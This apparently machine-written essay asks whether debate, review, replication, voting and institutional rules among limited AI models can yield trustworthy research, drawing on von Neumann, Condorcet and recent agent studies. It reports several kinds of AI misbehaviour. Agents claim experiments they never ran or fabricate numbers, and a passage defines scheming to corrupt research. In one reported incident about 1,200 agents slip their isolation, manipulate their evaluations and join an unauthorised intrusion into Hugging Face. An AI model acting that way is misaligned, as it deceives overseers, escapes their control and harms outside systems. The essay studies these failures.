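# Can structured protocols among limited AI models produce trustworthy research?

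## The question, the protocols and what trustworthy research means

A research agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and web search, in a loop to carry out research tasks with little supervision. Language-model systems have been writing complete scientific papers since 2024, and by 2026 people were running research agents in groups of hundreds or thousands. A single agent still makes many mistakes in research. Human scientists do too, yet science as a whole produces knowledge that people can build on, partly because scientists criticise and repeat one another's work under shared rules. Whether groups of current AI models can do the same is an open question.

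*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), for example, describes a community of about ten thousand agents with one broad aim, to improve the pretraining of language models (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text). A few hundred of the agents act as principal investigators, who belong to labs, compete for limited computing time and direct groups of other agents. The labs drifted towards a technique called growth, which means building a model from a smaller, already trained one instead of starting from nothing. One lab measured a small gain from growth but left open in its paper whether to count the computing used to train the small model, which matters a great deal if the aim is to save computing.

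A lab with no stake in those numbers then proposed to rebuild the whole training pipeline and count the small model's training as part of the grown model's computing. It reported that the grown model reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, an advantage more than twice as large as the earlier paper's. It ran each method three times, and the gap between the methods was nearly a hundred times the spread among the from-scratch runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. If the claim is wrong, the cause is probably something all the runs share, such as the way computing was counted or a badly tuned baseline. Several labs tested the claim without communicating with each other, and they did not all reach the same answer. When Asaria and colleagues wrote, the community was split, a new round of funding was open to settle the question, and nobody outside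 had reviewed the papers.

### One claim under three protocols

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for who produces, criticises and repeats the research, who makes decisions, and what each participant may see. Debate, review and replication would each treat the growth claim quite differently.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original debate game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who is a human in the original version, reads the exchange and decides which agent wins and which loses. For the growth claim, one debater would argue that the saving is real and the other that it comes from the bookkeeping. The judge would choose between them without running anything, and would see only the evidence that the debaters brought up, such as a line from a training log or a setting in the baseline.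 Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the debaters cannot forge what they reveal. The evidence must also be revealed, since a debate over a coin flip is useless if nobody uncovers the coin. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

In review, a reader examines finished work and scores it or recommends a decision, with no opponent to answer. How much a reviewer can check depends on the materials provided. Manuscript-only review provides just the written paper, while artifact-aware review adds the code, data and logs. A manuscript-only reviewer of the growth paper could ask whether the budget included the small model, but could not discover that a script had miscounted it. The community that Asaria and colleagues run also reviews proposals before the work begins. Three judges independently score each proposal: one on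 whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on whether it is a bet worth taking. That panel decided that the rebuild deserved funding, but did not judge whether the result was true.

Replication tests the same claim again with new data or an independently built experiment, while reproduction reruns the original analysis on the original data. The rebuild was a replication because the lab assembled the training text afresh. Its from-scratch baseline differed considerably from the earlier paper's, so the lab compared the grown model with its own control. Some principal investigators in this community are "skeptics", who compete for funds to repeat or refute results and may not exchange messages with the agents they check. A replicator contributes another measurement, but somebody still has to decide what the measurements show together when they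 conflict, and the growth claim is stuck at that point.

### Limited models

A model is limited for a given piece of research if nobody can rely on it to get that research right when it works alone. By that definition, the best public models of 2026 are limited for at least some serious work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. They showed those conditions to nine agents in advance and had each agent write 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because a paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The strongest agent on this check, running GPT-6 Astra, passed it on 11 of its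 15 papers. The grading was strict, since a single failed item was enough to fail a paper, and the grader was itself an agent running GPT-6 Astra. Even allowing for some grading mistakes, the results show that these agents' work on such problems needs checking.

"Limited" describes a model's relation to a given piece of research at a particular time. The same model can be limited for plasma physics and dependable for a routine proof. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of off-the-shelf agents work on optimisation theory and several areas of physical science, and found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had confirmed some of the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira also warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that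 date.

### Trustworthy research

Research is trustworthy when its stated confidence matches how often it is right and when others can check it. This definition involves three properties, and research can have some of them without the others.

Reliability is how often the accepted results are right. It depends on the checker, and any checker can fail in two ways: it can accept a false result or reject a true one. Suppose a share *b* of the claims coming in are true, the checker wrongly rejects a share *m* of the true ones, and it wrongly accepts a share *f* of the false ones. The share of accepted claims that are true is then

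*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) supply numbers to put into it. They gave a manuscript-only AI reviewer 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They judged from its reviews that it accepted 76% of the papers the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. If we assume, generously, that the conference's decisions were all correct, *b* would be 0.32, *m* 0.24 and *f* 0.52, and about 41% of the papers the AI reviewer accepted would be good, compared with 32% if papers were picked at random.

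The formula also shows why a catch rate means little by itself, since a referee who objects to everything catches every flaw. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which agents founded their own journal. The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection against 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected papers disclosed the limitation, and the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. Of the 11 drafts that escaped the objection, six were sound, which is barely better than the even split the referees started with.

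Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A community that says its results hold up 70% of the time is calibrated if they do, though it is not very reliable. One that presents its results as certain when 95% hold up is more reliable but overconfident. Calibration is easiest to lose when combining many results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new model and all rely on one unproven assumption. To use illustrative numbers, if each paper had an independent one-in-five chance of misleading, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But if the shared assumption has a one-in-five chance of being false, and its failure undoes every paper, the chance is one in five. The uncertainty stated in each paper could therefore be correct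 while the confidence drawn from all ten is badly wrong.

Checkability is whether somebody else can test a claim. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A result from a system that released neither may well be right, but an outsider has little means of checking it.

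How far checking can go depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. They suit an outside check, which is a test whose result does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a proof checker, a program run or a laboratory measurement. On fuzzy tasks, such as saying what a paper's findings imply, competent experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. The growth claim has parts of both kinds. How well a model predicts held-out text can be measured, but deciding what should count against the budget takes judgement. One of the early labs reported that a result of this kind gave two different verdicts depending on the accounting.

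### Honest error and sabotage

Everything so far concerns errors that models make without meaning to mislead anyone in particular. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish these from scheming, in which an agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective and might corrupt research to serve it. Their definition of scheming excludes isolated misbehaviour, such as gaming a test. "Honest error" is therefore a generous label, since it includes reporting an experiment that was never run, as long as the report serves no hidden objective. It also includes a case from the community of Asaria and colleagues, in which one agent found another lab's experiment on the shared machines, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its numbers.

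The distinction between accidental errors and sabotage matters because a saboteur can choose errors that a particular checker will miss. A checker's record against accidents is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch sabotage, which needs separate evidence. The two problems overlap somewhat, however. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval can concentrate an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to look, without anyone intending it.

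### What "without more capable models" rules out

In the strict sense, "limited AI models" means that no member of the group is stronger than the others, so any gain has to come from the rules and the members' differences. A looser reading allows unequal members, as long as none is stronger than the best model the public can use today.

An experiment can be relevant to only one of the two readings. Irving and colleagues designed debate for agents far more able than their judge, so a success for that design would not answer the question under the strict reading. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, three public agents of unequal quality reviewed every paper, including their own. The agents in the study that Maier describes ran on a mixture of models, about two thirds of them versions of Claude. Work on machine review and agent communities is therefore mostly relevant to the looser reading.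 The cleanest test of the strict reading would use copies of a single model, which are equal by construction. But copies also share weights and training data, so they are the most likely to produce correlated errors, where several models go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance.

### Why people ask

Human science is the main reason to think that structured protocols among limited AI models could produce trustworthy research. Individual scientists, and sometimes whole fields, have been wrong for long stretches. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example and credit the recovery to iteration, in which people proposed ideas, built on them, found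 flaws in them and revised them. They add that this works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology.

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the two of them would need months to fully review what their agents produced in a few weeks. If people cannot check such work, models will do some of the checking, whether or not anyone has shown that they do it well.

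The pressure is greatest in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers holds the field back, and report that their agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, that of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The larger hope is that today's models will do much of the safety work before stronger and less understood ones exist, with each generation helping to assess the next. That plan cannot rely on iteration to catch errors, because a mistaken verdict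 that a new model is safe could lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake.

One answer is that good protocols are enough, so limited models can produce trustworthy research together if they have well-designed rules for criticism and repetition. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* makes a related argument, that the main obstacle to automated alignment research comes from structural barriers and a lack of institutional capacity. A second answer is that the models' own ability sets the limit, because no procedure can supply a judgement that none of them can make. Bowkis and colleagues lean this way when they conclude that developers must train agents to do the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise work reliably. A third answer is that trust comes only from checks outside the models. Ding and colleagues take a similar view, holding that a discovery earns trust when a verifier, and not the model's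 own judgement, decides what counts.

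## The case that good protocols are enough

Engineers build dependable machines from parts that fail. Memory chips flip bits and radio links garble messages, but the devices that use them seldom give wrong results, because they store or send extra data and use it to correct errors. People who think good protocols are enough expect something similar of AI models. In their view, even if a model errs one time in ten, designers can arrange many such models into a system that errs much less often.

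### Voting among unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how far this can go. He first gave the material as lectures and published it in 1956, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes. His basic device was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and accept the output of the majority. Each output is a yes or a no, so two wrong copies always agree with each other. If each copy errs independently with probability *e*, the vote goes wrong when exactly two copies err or when all three do:

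3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

A majority vote among three copies that each err 10% of the time is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. With nine copies in three groups of three, a vote among the three group results is wrong about 0.23% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the votes are counted without error. In von Neumann's machines, the component that counted them could fail like any other. If the counter also errs 10% of the time, his formula gives the voted output an error rate of 12.2%, which is worse than using one copy with no vote. He showed that once the counter's error rate reaches one in six, repeated voting moves the output's error rate towards 50%, however accurate the copies were at the start. The same problem arises when one AI model reads the reports of three others and draws a conclusion from them.

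A machine that ends in a single component can be no more reliable than that component. Von Neumann got around this by replacing every wire with a bundle of thousands of wires, all carrying the same message. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle are on, the message is yes, and if at most 7% are on, it is no. He estimated that with components that err 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires would fail about 3% of the time, and one on bundles of 10,000 only a few times in ten billion. If the components err more than about 1.1% of the time, no bundle is large enough to make the machine reliable. Running a computer of 2,500 tubes for eight hours between errors would have meant multiplying everything by about 14,000, which von Neumann considered impractical with the technology he had. Running another copy of a language model is much easier, though each copy still costs money.

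A related theorem about human voters is much older. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members, under four premises:

- the voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct;
- every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one;
- *p* is greater than one half;
- the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.

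Under these premises, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its reliability approaches certainty. If 11 voters are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least 6 are right is about 92%. With 101 such voters, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. But if each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter. For example, the majority of 11 voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 25% of the time.

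With more than two possible answers, the members can be weaker still. They can be wrong most of the time, as long as their wrong answers are spread over different mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and spreads the rest of its answers evenly over seven mistakes, each of which comes up 10% of the time. If many independent copies vote, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes.

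### Why long tasks need correction at each step

Research involves many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step goes right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

On the longer task, voting after every step can work because about 99 in 100 proposals for each step are right, which gives the agents plenty of correct answers to choose from. Voting on the finished results would not help, because probably none of a hundred complete attempts would be correct.

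In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) therefore vote on each step separately. They ask fresh copies of a model for the next step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, suppose that there is only one possible wrong answer, which is the worst case because every mistake is then a vote for the same answer. Each vote is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*.

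Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*. Now turn every right vote in the sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is *p*^*w* × (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*). The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the second, whatever *w* was. Every way for the right answer to win pairs up with a way for the wrong answer to win, always in that same ratio, and one of the two answers is sure to win eventually. So the probability that the right answer wins is

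*p*^*k* / [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*] = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*].

With *p* = 0.99, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. A lead of three votes gives an error rate of about one in 970,000 per step, so the chance of finishing a million steps without an error is only 36%. A lead of four lowers the error rate to about one in 96 million and raises that chance to 99%, while the average number of votes per step increases only from about 3.1 to about 4.1.

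Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger at each step. Weak models can use the same method but need more votes. If each vote has only a 60% chance of being right, a 90% chance of completing a million steps requires a lead of 40, which takes about 200 votes per step.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models of 2025, working alone and without tools, could reliably solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed with more.

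The system, which they call MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives a description of the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. It sees nothing else of the puzzle's history. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model without special training for long reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues chose it after comparing the cost and error rates of several models on samples of the moves. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. They required a lead of three votes, which at that error rate gives a 99.9% chance of completing a million steps by the formula above, compared with about 35% for a lead of two.

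They also discarded any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A long, rambling response about which disk to move is usually a sign of faulty reasoning. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding these responses helped the vote mainly by removing cases in which several copies of the model made errors on the same move.

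The system solved the puzzle with no errors. Its members settled nearly all the moves within the first few votes, though one took 18 rounds. All were copies of one model, so the experiment is a clear positive result for the strict reading of the question, in which no member is stronger than the others.

But moving disks is very different from research. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and they say explicitly that they tested the ability to follow a plan, not the insight needed to devise one. They knew in advance how to divide the task into steps. They also knew the correct answer to every step, so they could measure the model's error rate beforehand and set the required voting lead to match. Agents that agreed on a move wrote exactly the same thing, so an ordinary program could count the votes without error, which removes von Neumann's problem of the fallible counter. The puzzle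 also has a simple known algorithm, so a short program could have solved it. The experiment shows that an error rate per step need not limit the length of a task if the steps are this simple and the mistakes this scattered.

Meyerson and colleagues have started working on tasks whose steps are not given in advance. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which is hard for language models to do unaided. This is a modest step towards research, because multiplication has a definite answer and well-known ways of splitting it up.

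### Splitting up hard questions

The idea of letting the workers divide the problem is older than these experiments. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped to design the debate game, described an idealised arrangement in which a person with limited time answers a hard question with the help of many copies of themselves. The person divides the question into easier ones and gives them to the copies. Each copy may divide its question further among other copies, and it returns its answer to whoever assigned the question. No copy has to understand the whole problem. This approach later became known as factored cognition.

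To check the growth claim from the community that Asaria and colleagues run, the worker at the top might ask how much computing the small model's training used, whether the lab tuned the baseline as carefully as the grown model, and whether the difference exceeds the variation between runs. The worker given the tuning question might ask one copy to list the settings each method used and another to find out how much each setting usually matters. A model that could not assess the entire paper might well manage each of these tasks.

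Christiano mainly wanted a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a scheme he called iterated amplification, developers train a model to imitate the answers of such a tree, replace the workers with the trained model, and repeat. This produces more capable models, so the scheme goes beyond the question of what limited models can do together. Only the tree itself matters here, and it does not require any worker to be more capable than the others.

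A tree needs error correction as much as a chain does. If every worker asks five sub-questions and the tree goes down six levels below the top, it contains 19,531 workers. If each worker errs 1% of the time and any error spoils the final answer, the tree will practically never be right. If workers instead vote at every point in the tree until one answer leads by three votes, the final answer is right about 98% of the time. Factored cognition and step-by-step voting therefore work well together, because splitting makes each question easy enough for a limited model and voting keeps small errors from piling up.

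### Institutions as the thing to design

A second argument for protocols starts from the way science is organised, which is looser than a vote. Scientists choose their own problems, criticise one another's papers, compete for money and sometimes repeat an experiment. They seldom vote or all answer the same question. The argument's advocates think that the institutions of science let fallible people produce reliable knowledge, and that designers could build suitable institutions for machines.

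Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) made an early version of this argument in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*. They maintained that the success of science depends critically on concurrency (many investigations go on at once) and pluralism (those investigations proceed from different points of view). They developed a variant of the programming language Ether to imitate this. Its programs could pursue several approaches to a problem at the same time while holding conflicting claims. The members of such a community were pieces of code, far more limited than any language model.

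The idea has returned now that people can run research agents by the thousand. Asaria and colleagues propose building institutions, which change what an agent can do and what it gains by doing it, instead of writing instructions. They cite an experiment with simulated markets in which an enforced set of rules cut severe collusion among language-model agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Telling the agents in their prompts not to collude brought no reliable improvement. This supports the claim that rules can change how the same models behave, but the experiment didn't test whether rules make their research correct.

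Asaria and colleagues cite a second result that is closer to research. With the same budget, 16 agents organised with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than 16 agents working independently. The researchers have not yet made that kind of comparison for their own, much larger community.

*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) concentrates on rewards. It proposes a shared record where agents from different organisations post their models, settings and intermediate results. When an agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both it and the original submitter receive a reward. Human researchers get little credit for repeating a colleague's work, but *MACC* would reward it directly. It would also give the original submitter a reason to describe the work well enough for others to repeat. A learning algorithm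 could adjust the rewards according to how well the community explores and how often its results reproduce. Oyama and colleagues present this as a testbed and have no results from it so far. They recognise that a submitter and a reproducer could collude to collect the reward for a fabricated result.

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing labour within a single research group. They write that language models on their own generate ideas but do not reliably falsify them. They describe a group with four kinds of agent, in which one proposes a model or an interpretation, one looks for inconsistencies, one tests predictions against data and one coordinates the rest. In a controlled demonstration, Denario, a similar system that some of them had built, found the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical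 defect.

Their four-part group differs from a vote because one critic can overturn a popular answer by finding a fault that the proposer missed. The agent that tests predictions against data can also use evidence beyond the models' opinions, which people who stress outside checks would call the most valuable part of the arrangement. Jimenez and colleagues do not think better-organised agents are enough by themselves. They want scientific institutions redesigned around verification and accountability, and they worry that false results will enter the literature faster than anybody can check them.

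In November 2026, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gave perhaps the most explicit statement of the institutional view. Törnberg argues that the same population of agents can produce very different results under different rules, and he uses an incident from July 2026 to show how much organisation can add. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and achieved things that isolated agents probably could not have. But organisation did not make them more trustworthy. They also manipulated their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

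Törnberg therefore treats reliability as something that designers must aim at separately. Among his seven principles are several that could serve as rules for a machine journal:

- Operators who want to publish must first earn credits by having their agents do adequate reviews.
- Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, from different model families, and each records a judgement before seeing the others'.
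- Reviewers assess whether a claim is sound separately from whether it is important, so that replications and negative results can get in.
- Publication is provisional, and agents earn rewards for later challenges and corrections.

He has built a journal for research agents, MoltJournal, that uses rules of this kind. He does not assume the rules will work, because he took them from research on human institutions and agents may respond to them differently. He proposes giving populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, changing only the rules, and measuring what happens. Some of the tests would use problems with independently verifiable answers or papers with known errors. These experiments would test whether protocols are enough much more directly than the Towers of Hanoi can, but they are still mostly a plan.

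### The premises

Put together, the argument for protocols goes roughly like this:

1. Limited models can split a piece of research into parts that they can handle, and can put the answers back together.
2. On each part, the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.
3. The models' errors are independent, or close to it.
4. Whoever or whatever combines the answers rarely makes a mistake in doing so.
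5. Therefore, with enough repetition, the group can make the chance of a wrong result as small as it likes.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, at least where a single correct answer exists. The disagreement is about how much research satisfies them.

Those who think the models' ability sets the limit mostly dispute the claim that models can split research up. Deciding which questions to ask about the growth claim may take the same judgement as answering it, in which case splitting the work only moves the difficulty to the choice of questions. They can also deny that the right answer is the most common one on the parts that matter. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, voting until one side leads by ten gives the right answer less than 2% of the time. The group would then almost always report the wrong answer, and the ten-vote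 margin would make it look more certain than any one model's answer.

Debate is meant to work without that premise. If one debater finds the flaw in a popular answer and can show it to the judge, it doesn't matter how many models missed it. The dispute over debate is whether a judge weaker than the debaters can recognise the better case.

The dispute over whether different models make the same mistakes is about whether their errors are independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires in his bundles at random so that errors would not line up, and he admitted that his simple assumption about failures was unrealistic. Models that learned from much the same text may share mistakes that no shuffling removes.

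The claim about combining the answers is easy to overlook, because in the Towers of Hanoi a program did the counting. Two reviews of a paper never match word for word, so somebody has to judge whether they raise the same objection and whether it is right. A model doing that job can make mistakes, like von Neumann's fallible counter. Experiments on machine review measure how often such a model errs, and people who think trust comes only from outside checks want something other than a model to do the judging. The institutional version of the argument also assumes that agents will follow the rules as the designers intend, reviewing carefully and challenging results that deserve it. Human science has already tried many of these rules, and its record gives some idea of how often they work.

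## The case that the members' own ability sets the limit

People who think the members' ability sets the limit hold that rules for debate, review and replication only select among things the members have already produced, just as a vote can only return an answer that one of the voters gave. The group therefore needs at least one member who can come up with the right answer, and it needs members who can recognise it. On this view, good rules can help the group make better use of these abilities but can't create them.

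### Many attempts and an imperfect checker

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1%, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about one in 2,000. Enough repetition can make a rare success almost certain, but if the model can't solve the problem at all, *p* is zero and the chance stays at zero however large *k* becomes. In practice it is hard to tell a very small *p* from zero. After 500 failures in a row, one can be reasonably confident only that *p* is below about 0.6%.

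Someone still has to pick out the right answers. Of 500 attempts at *p* = 1%, about 5 will be right and 495 wrong. A checker that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept, on average, 4.5 right answers and 49.5 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted answers will be right. More attempts don't raise that percentage. With 5,000 attempts, the checker would accept about 540 answers, and still only about 8% would be right. For half the accepted answers to be right, the checker would have to pass fewer than 1% of the wrong ones.

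More checkers can help if they make their mistakes independently. A second checker with the same error rates would then raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 8% to about 45%, and a third would raise it to 88%. If all three accepted the same wrong answers, the share would stay at 8%.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a real case of this selection problem, a partly automated search for solutions to 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The search flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful.

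### Discussion among equals

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that discussion by itself doesn't make agents more likely to be right, even though it lets one agent point out a mistake that another has missed, which voting alone doesn't. In the procedure they call debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, and after a few rounds they vote. Unlike in the debate game that Irving and colleagues designed, no agent has to defend a side and there is no judge.

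Their theorem treats each agent as having a certain amount of weight on each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one unit to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Say that five agents each start with 10 units, 6 of them on the right answer. Each agent is right 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answers in the first round are right. Each agent then has, on average, 9 of its 15 units on the right answer, which is still 60%. More generally, an agent with total weight *A* and a share *p* on the right answer hears *n* answers, of which *np* are right on average. Its expected new share is

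(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

A particular discussion may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average doesn't move. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The theorem assumes that each agent listens to others that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, which is true of identical agents that all hear one another. The result depends more on a second assumption, that agents count answers without giving more weight to better arguments, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. People hope discussion will help because good arguments should persuade more than bad ones, but only experiments can show whether they do among language models.

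Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense, to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A single copy averaged 72.1%, and a vote without any discussion averaged 76.9%. Nine kinds of discussion, which varied in the number of rounds and who saw whose answers, averaged between 65.5% and 73.8%. A small Llama model showed a similar pattern. Discussion beat voting on some sets, such as the common-sense questions, where the best discussion result was 85.7% and voting alone got 83.0%. The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Voting after discussion may have been less accurate because copies that have read one another's answers no longer make independent mistakes.

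In another version, Choi and colleagues made each agent keep a right answer once it had given one. This raised the average to between 82% and 84%, though it cannot be done in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. The agents had evidently found many right answers that they later abandoned or were outvoted on. Two realistic versions that nudged agents towards the majority averaged 74% to 76%, no better than a plain vote. Recognising right answers was therefore a large part of the difficulty on these questions. But the models were small, and the questions had short answers, which leave little room for the long arguments research involves.

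### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team uses more computing than one agent giving one answer, so a fair comparison lets the single agent spend as much as the whole team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

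- agents that work separately and have their outputs joined together without comparison;
- agents that report to a coordinator;
- agents that discuss the task as peers;
- agents that do both.

The table gives the average success rates of the single agent and of the best kind of team for each task. Picking the best kind of team after seeing the results slightly overstates how well teams do.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
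|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Using a team changed results by an average of −0.3% in relative terms across all the teams and tasks. Financial analysis gained most because it splits naturally, with one agent reading company filings while others follow the news or look at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team put one agent in charge of the recipe and another in charge of the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

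Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to bring little or no gain. This finding held up best in their statistical checks, and it supports the ability view. They also mixed strong and weak models in 13 teams doing web research. Compared with similar teams made up only of the strong model, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, while mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher. Kim and colleagues attribute the peer teams' result largely to the stronger member.

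But the financial result is hard to reconcile with the idea that protocols add nothing, since the same models nearly doubled their success rate on the same budget. That budget was also tiny for research, at about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent is lowest at about eight agents and higher in larger groups, though token use does not measure correctness.

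*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compares a group of nine agents with a single agent, Autoresearch, in a setting closer to research. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and have the same amount of computing for experiments. The nine agents propose experiments on a shared forum, criticise one another's proposals before running anything, and keep a common record of failures. If a team goes about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents return to discussion and may form new teams.

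On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the group averaged the 74th percentile of human entries and the single agent the 66th. Most of the difference came from drug discovery, and the two tied on protein engineering. In a task to improve the training of a small language model, the group needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took the single agent 65. Both then started from a program that the group had already improved, with the same list of dead ends. From there, the single agent made no accepted improvements in 100 experiments, while the group made seven in 93, although one of these was a recalibration of the starting point.

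In that last test, the group's first improvement was to change the order of operations in the model's attention mechanism, an idea the single agent never proposed in its 100 attempts. In the formula for repeated attempts, the single agent's *p* for this idea was small and perhaps zero, yet a group running on the same model found it. How the agents were organised seems to have mattered as well as their number. When Gao and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing one another's results and comments, performance fell on all four tasks they tested.

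They gave the group and the single agent equal computing for experiments, but the group generated more text. A single agent allowed to generate as much text might have closed some of the gap. A program also scored every experiment, so the agents seldom had to judge for themselves whether an idea had worked.

### Whether the critic has to be stronger

If recognising mistakes is the hard part, a strong critic might help more than an equal one. Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, tested this with a system called SCALAR on three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory. One model, the actor, wrote a solution. A critic commented on it and the actor revised it, making up to four attempts in all. A separate judge model scored each attempt out of 100 against a reference solution.

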